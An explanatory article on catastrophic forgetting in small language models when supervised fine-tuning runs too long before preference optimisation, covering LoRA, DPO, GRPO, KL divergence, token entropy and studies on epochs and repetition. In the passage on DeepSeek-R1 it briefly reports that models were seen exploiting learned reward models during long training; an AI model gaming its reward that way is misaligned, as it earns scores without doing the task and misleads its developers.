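# Catastrophic forgetting from excessive supervised fine-tuning before preference optimisation in small language models

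## The training stages and the measures used to judge them

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's earlier abilities caused by training it on something else. In small language models (roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets), it often arises during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation usually follows, and it trains the model SFT has produced on judgements that one answer is better than another. If developers run SFT too long on narrow data, the model can lose general ability, become over-confident, or respond poorly to the later training, and each of these problems can occur without the others.

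The forgetting problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that contain a one, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 that contain a two. After one round of this training, the network no longer answered the first set correctly. They also adapted a human memory experiment in which people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cue words. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people retained about half of the first list, while the network retained almost none of it. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in models of recognition memory, and adding units to the network did not prevent it.

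When McCloskey and Cohen (1989) mixed the two word lists in training, the network learned both. The forgetting came from learning the lists one after the other. SFT normally follows the same sequential pattern, since it starts after pretraining has ended and usually runs without the pretraining data.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training models with a handful of processors, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue it with a question about the capital of Germany, because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training text. The model has probably learned that the capital is Paris, but it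 has not learned to answer consistently when asked.

SFT supplies the habit. A developer pairs the prompt, $x$, with an example answer, $y$, here just "Paris." Training then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The quantity it pushes down, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the example answer, added up token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

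Suppose the answer has two tokens, the word and the full stop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The whole answer then has probability 0.4, and the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16.

The SFT loss reaches zero only when the model gives the example answer a probability of exactly 1, which leaves no probability for "The capital of France is Paris," an equally good answer. The formula has no term for the quality of the alternatives. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, similarly notes that a demonstration can show the right tone, format and facts without identifying which of them distinguishes it from another acceptable reply. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe another weakness, which SFT shares with other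 kinds of imitation. The model always continues from the expert's words during training but from its own in use, where small errors can compound.

An epoch of SFT is one full pass through the examples, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Training loss is the loss on the examples the model trains on, and validation loss is the loss on similar examples that the developers hold back. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps, while the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. This is a healthy run by the usual standard, but the loss doesn't measure abilities such as French or arithmetic, so the curve would look much the same even if the model had lost them.

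Validation loss is a better guide, though not a dependable one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant in sizes from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. They trained on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but further epochs kept improving people's ratings of the answers. They therefore chose their SFT checkpoint using scores from a model that predicts human preferences.

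### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheaper method. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 4.2 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 16 adjusts 65,536, or 1.6% of that. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can merge $BA$ into $W_0$. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, training only 0.3 million parameters. The model averaged 87.2 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with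 a published 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can forget even though its original weights are frozen, because the added term acts on every input, not just on the kind in the fine-tuning data. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model learned about the same number of new answers with each method. Of the questions it had previously got right, it got 46.5% wrong after full fine-tuning and 50.4% wrong after LoRA.

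Earlier work had found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced that pattern on GPT-2, but only when it compared the methods at the single learning rate where each learned best. When lower learning rates were included and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) was the same as in pretraining, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but compared it only with five other parameter-efficient methods. LoRA certainly reduces memory use, but it seems to preserve old abilities only sometimes, and comparisons that ignore the learning rate are weak evidence.

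### Preference optimisation: fixed pairs or fresh answers

After SFT, the model might answer the France question with "Paris" or with a paragraph on French geography that eventually names Paris. Both answers are correct, but most people would prefer the first. Preference optimisation uses such judgements to train the model, in one of two ways.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) devised a loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model. This copy, called the reference policy, is normally the SFT checkpoint. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that chooses the output.) DPO needs little compute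 because the model generates no text during training.

In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both answers of each pair beforehand. But Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would want to reuse public datasets, in which case the answers may come from elsewhere. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, trained a one-billion-parameter mathematics model on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Training on answers that others wrote or that were fixed in advance is called off-policy.

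Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model writes new answers as it trains, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, people ranked sets of answers, Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings, and the reward model then scored the language model's answers. The algorithm needs a baseline to compare each score with, because a score of 0.7 could be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one.

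Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In Verma's example, four attempts at a question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the two correct attempts are 0.5 above it and the two wrong ones 0.5 below. GRPO divides these gaps by the standard deviation, also 0.5, to get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

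If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Prignano and colleagues discard such groups and look for problems that the model solves about half the time. The state of the SFT checkpoint matters so much partly because a model that has come to put nearly all its probability on one answer tends to give that answer in all four attempts.

Both algorithms usually include a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. Standard PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly in the loss. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and a model that moves far enough from the reference policy will produce text that scores well but reads badly. When the reference policy is the SFT checkpoint, the penalty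 helps preserve the faults of SFT as well as its benefits.

Some reinforcement learning uses no human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large reasoning model trained with a program that checks whether the mathematical answer matches or the code passes its tests, with a further reward for following the required format. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training. Much of the evidence on over-confidence after SFT comes from training with checkable answers. It should be applied to preferences with some caution, because four wrong answers to a sum all earn zero, while a human judge could still pick the least bad of four mediocre essays.

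Current recipes often use both kinds of second stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 as going from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In this sequence, the handoff, the point where SFT stops and its checkpoint becomes the start of the next stage, happens once, but it can also happen repeatedly. Prignano and colleagues began with distillation (imitation of a stronger model's token probabilities, which does much the same job as SFT), continued with DPO and two runs of reinforcement learning, and went back to SFT twice before a final reinforcement learning run.

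### KL divergence, token entropy and Pass@k

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the usual measure of how far a model has moved from its reference policy. For a trained model with probabilities $p$ and a reference with probabilities $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose only two first tokens are possible after the France prompt, "Paris" and "The", and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained model also gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes this second value to about 0.51. A real model spreads probability over many thousands of tokens at every position, but the sum has the same form.

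Token entropy needs only one model. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06, which is close to certainty. Entropy does not measure whether the model is right. A model that puts 0.99 on "Lyon" has the same entropy as one that puts 0.99 on "Paris". Low entropy is desirable for an easy factual question, but it becomes a concern when several answers, or several ways of reaching an answer, should remain possible.

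Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model has an even chance of solving each of ten problems, its Pass@1 is 50% on average and its Pass@8 is above 99%. If another model always solves six of the ten and never solves the other four, its Pass@1 and Pass@8 are both 60%. The second model looks better to a user who asks once, but the first is probably the better candidate for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen correct answers that appear in the samples. In one case Verma observed, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points while Pass@64 fell by about three.

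### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

Under GRPO, a base model given the France prompt four times may write four more quiz questions, all of which score zero. Verma's first run failed in this way, with the reward at 0.000 for 156 steps. A later project, a model that uses a search engine, stalled for the same reason, because its malformed search queries made every attempt fail the format check. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples ended the stall. The reward function had not changed, but some attempts now passed and others failed, so the algorithm could compare them.

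DPO cannot stall in quite this way, since its pairs exist before training begins, so the case for doing SFT first is more practical. Sebastian Raschka argues that a model which already knows the chat format can use its limited comparison data to learn finer distinctions, and that its answers are plausible enough to make informative pairs. The developers of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, found that DPO without SFT failed to teach the model to chat. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports a similar result for OPT-350M, a much smaller model with 350 million parameters. DPO alone did not beat SFT alone, but DPO after SFT gave some improvement. The test was weak because it used a single epoch of DPO, only LoRA and noisy labels.

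SFT comes first by convention rather than mathematical necessity, as Sebastian Raschka notes. R1-Zero is a famous exception. *DeepSeek-R1*'s developers skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to a base model with hundreds of billions of parameters, raising its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so its groups of answers contained the disagreement that GRPO needs. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and for the finished R1 the developers restored an initial round of SFT on thousands of examples.

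The need for supervised fine-tuning first seems to depend on whether the base model already produces some attempts worth rewarding, and a small model facing an unfamiliar format often doesn't. Verma estimates that a few hundred to a few thousand good examples are often enough to get it to that point. That is far fewer than the 13,000 prompts InstructGPT used over 16 epochs, although InstructGPT had to learn a far wider range of tasks.

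## Overfitting, memorisation and over-training are different things

Sixteen epochs on 13,000 prompts sounds like too much training, but whether it is depends on what "too much" means. A model is overfitting if its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on unseen examples of the same task rises. It has memorised an example if it can reproduce the answer word for word from the prompt. A developer has over-trained it if an earlier SFT checkpoint would have led to a better model after the next stage of training. ("Catastrophic overtraining", despite its name, is about pretraining: the longer it lasts, the more a model can lose when someone later fine-tunes it.)

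Forgetting is also distinct, because it concerns abilities that the fine-tuning data does not exercise. People often use all these terms for the same run, sometimes correctly, but each has its own test, and a model can fail one test and pass the others.

### Testing for each problem

Developers detect overfitting by checking whether the validation loss has started to rise, rather than by how far it is above the training loss. That gap can become very wide, and one GPT-2 model reached a loss of 0.033 on its training data and 0.770 on unseen data.

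Memorisation can be measured using only the training examples. Researchers often use token accuracy, the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given all the correct preceding tokens. Predicting tokens this way is easier than reciting the whole answer. At 98% token accuracy, a model ranks the wrong token first about 20 times in a 1,000-token answer. If it generated the answer on its own, it would probably depart from the original within the first hundred tokens. Only accuracy very close to 100% indicates verbatim recall.

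Over-training takes more compute to test for than overfitting or memorisation, because no measurement on the SFT checkpoint can establish whether it has happened. The developer has to run the next stage from at least two checkpoints and compare the final models. The answer also depends on the next stage, so a checkpoint that is past its best for reinforcement learning might still be a good start for DPO.

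Overfitting doesn't always make answers worse, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to one wording. Suppose SFT has taught a model to name capitals with short answers such as "Paris." and "Madrid.", while a held-out example uses "The capital of Italy is Rome." Further training on short answers might cut the probability of that sentence from 0.2 to 0.02, which raises its loss from 1.6 to 3.9. The model is overfitting by the usual measure, but it still gets the capital right, and many people would prefer the shorter answer.

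A model can also memorise without overfitting. If a quarter of the training answers end with the same safety notice, the model will soon reproduce it word for word. This will lower the validation loss, because the held-out answers contain the notice too.

A chemistry model described in *Solvent* (2026) is a good example of over-training without clear overfitting. The 8-billion-parameter model plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to chemicals that a laboratory can buy. Its validation loss had largely levelled off after one epoch of SFT, but training for three epochs raised the average success rate from 26.42% to 32.94%. After reinforcement learning, however, the one-epoch model reached 53.40% and the three-epoch model only 47.43%. A developer who looked only at the SFT results would have chosen the wrong checkpoint, and would have seen little sign of the problem in the validation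 loss.

Forgetting can also occur without overfitting. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. In an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly above the small range, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined. Under the original rule, the loss on unseen hands kept falling and accuracy kept rising, so the validation loss would not have revealed the forgetting.

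The word "forgetting" needs some caution here. Jin and colleagues measured the decline from the best SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so part of what the model lost was something SFT had taught it a little earlier. They found a similar pattern in a more ordinary setting, with Qwen2.5-3B and a public set of reasoning examples. Between the best checkpoint and the end of SFT, the model's average on six tests outside mathematics fell from 46.36 to 41.98, while its mathematics average rose from 48.45 to 51.04. The decline is real, but modest compared with that of McCloskey and Cohen's network, which lost nearly everything.

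The remaining case is a checkpoint that has overfitted but is still the best starting point for the next stage. This should be possible, since differences in wording alone can raise validation loss, but clean demonstrations are harder to find, and the two historical results that people might cite do not show it.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

People preferred InstructGPT's overfitted SFT models, which trained for 16 epochs, but reinforcement learning started from different models. Ouyang and colleagues trained those separately for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They also chose the learning rate differently, looking for a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. The success of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that overfitting is harmless.

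OpenAI used a long SFT run when SFT was the final product and a short one when it was a starting point for PPO. The two runs also differed in learning rate and data, so this is not a controlled comparison. Ouyang and colleagues said they mixed in pretraining data because it helped PPO, but they gave no such reason for the shorter run. InstructGPT therefore doesn't show that 16 epochs would have been good preparation for PPO.

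A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) also reported, in *LIMA*, that loss worsened while answer quality improved. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, far larger than the small models covered here, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. As training went on, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave the model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored perplexity and picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

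LIMA proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. If so, it is less surprising that a thousand examples can be enough, or that several passes over them help. But LIMA had no preference stage, so over-training in the sense used here could not arise. Both results also come from early base models, GPT-3 and the first Llama, so they are more useful as history than as advice on how many epochs to use now.

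### Does repeating a few reasoning examples help?

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested repetition much more carefully than earlier work in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. Each update used one example, so a model could train on 51,200 examples once, 3,200 examples 16 times, or 400 examples 128 times. The examples came from the OLMo 3 training data and contained long written-out reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) on mathematics, coding, instructions and general conversation.

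Kopiczko and colleagues trained every combination separately from the base model, with its own learning-rate schedule, so no result was just an early checkpoint of a longer run. They used the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 examples, which if anything should have favoured the single pass. They tested the models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The table gives average accuracy on these tests, with token accuracy on the training examples in brackets.

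| Epochs × examples | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Every model scored more than twice as high after sixteen epochs on 3,200 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. In OLMo 3 7B, validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, while test accuracy improved and then held steady. By the definitions above, the model had overfitted and memorised its training data, yet it was much better at reasoning than the model trained for one epoch, which had done neither.

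The size of the model seems to matter, though. Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs and lost more than half of its score by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until token accuracy reaches 100%, because the gains level off around there. Following this rule would have meant training Qwen3-4B slightly too long, since it scored 29.1% when its token accuracy was 96.1% and had dropped to 25.7% by 99.9%.

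Kopiczko and colleagues leave open what the models learned from the extra epochs. Part of the answer is that the models learned to finish their responses. Only 24% of answers from the single-epoch models ended before the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an answer that never ends cannot be correct. The GPQA scores are consistent with this. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but OLMo 3 7B scored 11.5% after one epoch. Some of the benefit of repetition therefore comes from learning to stop, and this benefit would probably shrink if the examples were short enough for a model to learn the format in one pass.

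The reasoning in the examples also didn't have to be right. Kopiczko and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and after 16 epochs it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% when trained on correct solutions. This fits the idea that SFT was drawing out an ability the base model already had, but they note that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems and been more useful for that reason.

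Repetition did not increase forgetting either. OLMo 3 7B lost some accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, however it was trained. For the same number of updates, it lost less from many epochs on 200 examples than from one epoch on a larger set. MMLU compares the probabilities of the answer options, so this result does not depend on whether the model can finish a long answer.

### When supervised fine-tuning is only the first stage

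Kopiczko and colleagues did not test a later stage, and their measurements are mixed evidence about what would happen in one. Token entropy on the validation examples fell as the epochs increased, which is a bad sign for reinforcement learning because it needs some variety among the answers it compares. But OLMo 3 7B's average Pass@k rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32, which is a good sign.

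Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, followed SFT with reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half of the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs gave a better SFT model than two epochs on the same data, but a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning. They also found that validation loss helped to predict performance after reinforcement learning, so it is worth recording even though it is a poor measure of SFT quality.

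These findings don't contradict those of Kopiczko and colleagues, who asked which SFT model reasons best, not which one would improve most with reinforcement learning. But using the 32 or 128 epochs from their table before reinforcement learning would be a mistake. *Solvent* got better results with one epoch than with three, and Kang and colleagues with two than with eight, so the best number probably varies with the data and the model. All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, not from human preferences.

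Yu, Guo and colleagues reach much the same view in their October 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They conclude that when SFT is used alone, the model needs enough training to absorb the reasoning patterns, but that too much may be undesirable when reinforcement learning follows. They cite two further studies in which early SFT checkpoints made better starting points.

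The survey also points out that studies disagree about how performance changes outside the training task. Jin and colleagues found that it rose and then fell, while Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that it fell and then recovered. They trained Qwen3-14B, which is above the small-model range, on about 20,000 mathematics examples. After one epoch it was better than the base model at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight epochs it was also better at following instructions, scoring 68.9% against the base model's 64.2%. Anyone who stopped after the first epoch would have mistaken too little training for lasting damage from SFT.

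Yu and colleagues suggest that the two groups' results may differ because they tested different tasks. This is plausible for the card game, where learning that a king counts as 10 interferes with a test in which it counts as 13. It is less convincing for the Qwen2.5-3B result, which came from general reasoning data and ordinary tests. Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. When Ren and colleagues repeated their experiment on smaller models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions recovered less than the largest one, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version showed little gain or a loss on every test, even late in training. A developer therefore can't assume that a very small model will recover.

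### Narrow data and repeated data

Discussions of long SFT runs often blame "narrow" data, which can mean few different prompts, a single format for prompts or answers, or a single domain. Data can be narrow in one of these ways but not another. Ten thousand customer-service tickets provide many prompts from one domain. The 200 examples that Kopiczko and colleagues repeated were few, but they came at random from a mixture of mathematics, code and conversation.

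The LIMA project tested the effect of format on a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues compared training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary a good deal, with training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The answers in both sets were high quality, but the model trained on Stack Exchange got clearly better grades. They acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways. When they added more Stack Exchange examples of the same kind, increasing the amount of data up to 16-fold, the grades stayed about the same.

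Ren and colleagues tested the effect of domain by training Qwen3-8B on either varied mathematics problems or Countdown, a single game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both sets had about 20,000 examples with reasoning written by the same larger model, and both runs lasted eight epochs. Training on Countdown raised the score on a standard mathematics test by a surprising amount, from 76.8% to 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for the varied problems. But it lowered instruction following from 54.8% to 52.3%, while the varied problems raised it to 56.6%. Since the amount of repetition was the same, the difference must come from the data.

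Another of their experiments varied repetition instead. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, Qwen3-14B scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight epochs on 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one epoch on 20,000. Eight epochs on all 20,000 raised the score to 66.0%, but that run processed eight times as many examples per update and so used far more computation. Repetition improved the score, and more varied examples probably improved it further.

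Narrowness and repetition harm a model in different ways. Repetition pushes the same answers towards a probability of 1, which produces memorisation and, eventually, over-confidence. Narrowness determines which abilities get no practice. A single pass over 100,000 different invoices repeats nothing, but no example in it would correct the model if its French got worse. Two hundred varied conversations, each repeated a hundred times, could make a model badly over-confident in 200 answers while still giving its French some practice. Developers of small models often have both problems because they have only a few hundred examples from one domain, and cutting the number of epochs solves only the repetition.

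A developer who suspects that an SFT run went on too long therefore has three different tests available, and they predict different things:

| Problem | Test | What a positive result predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Loss on unseen examples of the same task rises while training loss falls | The model gives less probability to other people's wording of an answer. Its own answers may be better or worse. |
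| Memorisation | The model reproduces training answers word for word, or its token accuracy on them is close to 100% | More epochs on the same examples will probably add little, and may do harm in a smaller model. |
| Over-training | The same next stage, run from an earlier checkpoint, gives a better final model | An earlier handoff would pay off for that next stage, even if the later checkpoint scores higher after SFT. |

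## How fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model forget

A model fine-tuned on narrow data forgets because the updates that teach it the new task also change weights that its other abilities, such as French, depend on. Narrow data leaves most of these abilities without practice, but lack of practice alone does not cause forgetting, because the weights stay the same until training changes them.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define the problem formally. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the weights of the base model, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ the weights after SFT, and $D_{\text{OOD}}$ a set of data from outside the SFT set (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). The model has suffered catastrophic forgetting if its loss on the outside data is much higher after fine-tuning than before:

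$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{FT}}, D_{\text{OOD}}) \gg \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{OOD}})$$

The definition doesn't specify how much higher the loss has to be, and the result depends on which outside data the developer tests. Tests that use only English data won't detect that a model has forgotten French. The definition also uses the base model for comparison, so the decline that Jin and colleagues measured from their best SFT checkpoint would not count as forgetting unless the model ended up worse than it was before SFT. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models, all four lost some general ability, and higher learning rates made the decline worse.

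### The SFT loss has no term for old abilities

The SFT loss is a sum over the fine-tuning examples and nothing else. Each update moves the weights against the gradient of this loss, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. Call that gradient $g_{\text{SFT}}$, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on some old task, such as French. After a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the old loss changes by approximately

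$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{SFT}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the model's French improves along with the new task, but if they point in opposing directions, its French gets worse. SFT never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so it doesn't distinguish between two updates that lower the SFT loss equally, even if one of them would ruin the model's French. During pretraining, French text appeared regularly, and its gradient would have corrected the damage.

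A model with two weights can show the effect. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 1. The old task has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, which the model already gets right. The new task has the input (1, 1) and the target 0, but the model outputs 2. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient on the new example is the same for both weights, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount. Once each has fallen by $t$, the weights are $(1-t, 1-t)$, the new loss is $2(1-t)^2$ and the old loss is $t^2/2$.

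| $t$ | Weights | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.405 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The first half of the path lowers the new-task loss by 1.5 and raises the old-task loss by only 0.125. The last tenth lowers the new-task loss by 0.02 and raises the old-task loss by 0.095, almost five times as much. If both tasks matter equally, the best place to stop is $t = 0.8$, which training reaches after about seven steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Every later step raises the old-task loss by more than it lowers the new-task loss, but a developer who watched only the new-task loss would see it continue to fall.

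Weights of (1, −1) would solve both tasks perfectly. Gradient descent on the new example alone never reaches them, because that example changes both weights by the same amount, and reaching (1, −1) requires changing only the second. Training on the old example as well would bring the weights to (1, −1), which is the idea behind replay.

The solution (0, 0), which loses the old task, is 1.41 away from the starting weights, while (1, −1), which preserves it, is 2 away. Keeping the weights close to where they started therefore doesn't guarantee that old abilities survive. Forgetting depends on whether the two tasks use the same weights in conflicting ways. If the new input had been (0, 1), training would have changed only the second weight, without affecting the old task. A language model has billions of weights and far more ways to satisfy both tasks, but its prompts also share most of those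 weights, so some interference is hard to avoid.

### Learning a style can change the meaning of answers

The two-weight model had to produce a new output for a new kind of input. Forgetting can also happen when the old and new tasks follow the same rule and every example answer is correct. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all right answers to 2 + 2, but the training examples may always use the same one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a model simple enough to analyse exactly, that learning such a preference can by itself cause mistakes on a task the model had already mastered.

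In Liang and colleagues' model, a prompt is a list of numbers and an answer is a single token. The tokens fall into two classes by meaning, such as "yes" and "no", with several wordings in each. The model scores each token with a weighted sum of the prompt's numbers and outputs the highest-scoring one. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for training, so this is a linear-softmax model. The researchers split each token's score into its class average, which represents meaning, and its difference from that average, which represents style.

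Suppose the right answer to an old prompt is "yes", and the "yes" tokens have an average score of 1.0 and the "no" tokens 0.6. If the model has no preference among wordings, it answers correctly. Now suppose SFT has taught it to favour "Nope" over other ways of saying no, which raises the score of "Nope" on this prompt by 0.8 to 1.4, while the favourite wording of "yes" rises by only 0.1 to 1.1. The model now wrongly answers "Nope", even though the average scores of the "yes" and "no" tokens haven't changed.

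For the same weights and prompt, SFT and reinforcement learning push the class averages in the same direction, but they affect style differently. The reward depends only on meaning, so a model that starts with no preference among wordings never develops one under reinforcement learning with exact gradients. SFT creates a preference and ties it to features the new task's prompts share. Old prompts with those features then get the same boost to the favoured wording.

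Liang and colleagues then compared the two methods from a checkpoint that made no mistakes on the old task. Reinforcement learning kept the error at zero on both tasks. SFT caused errors on both early in training if the new prompts had something in common and the teacher's preference was stronger in one class than in the other. In simulations with eight tasks in a row, they averaged each update over 10,000 prompts to remove sampling noise. SFT caused some forgetting at every learning rate they tried, and reinforcement learning caused none. The difference between the methods disappeared when they gave the teacher no preference among wordings.

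The proof shows that this mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence about what share of the forgetting in real language models comes from it. The model in the proof gives one-token answers and cannot change how it represents a prompt. The harm is also temporary, because the SFT errors fall back to zero with small enough steps and unlimited training. The result therefore explains how correct examples can do damage, but it does not show that longer SFT is always worse.

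### Staying close to the model's own answers

Rewarding correct answers lets the model keep its own wording, so training changes it less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this is the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

For the France prompt, suppose the original model gives "Paris." a probability of 0.3, "The capital is Paris." another 0.3, and wrong answers the remaining 0.4. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and strengthens the correct ones. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, each correct answer ends up at 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. SFT on the single example "Paris." pushes the probability of that wording towards 1 and the divergence towards ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. At these endpoints, both models always answer correctly, but the SFT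 model's divergence is more than twice as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that, among all the policies that always earn the reward, reinforcement learning converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. As they acknowledge, neural networks do not generally meet the proof's assumptions about the set of possible models, so the experiments matter more.

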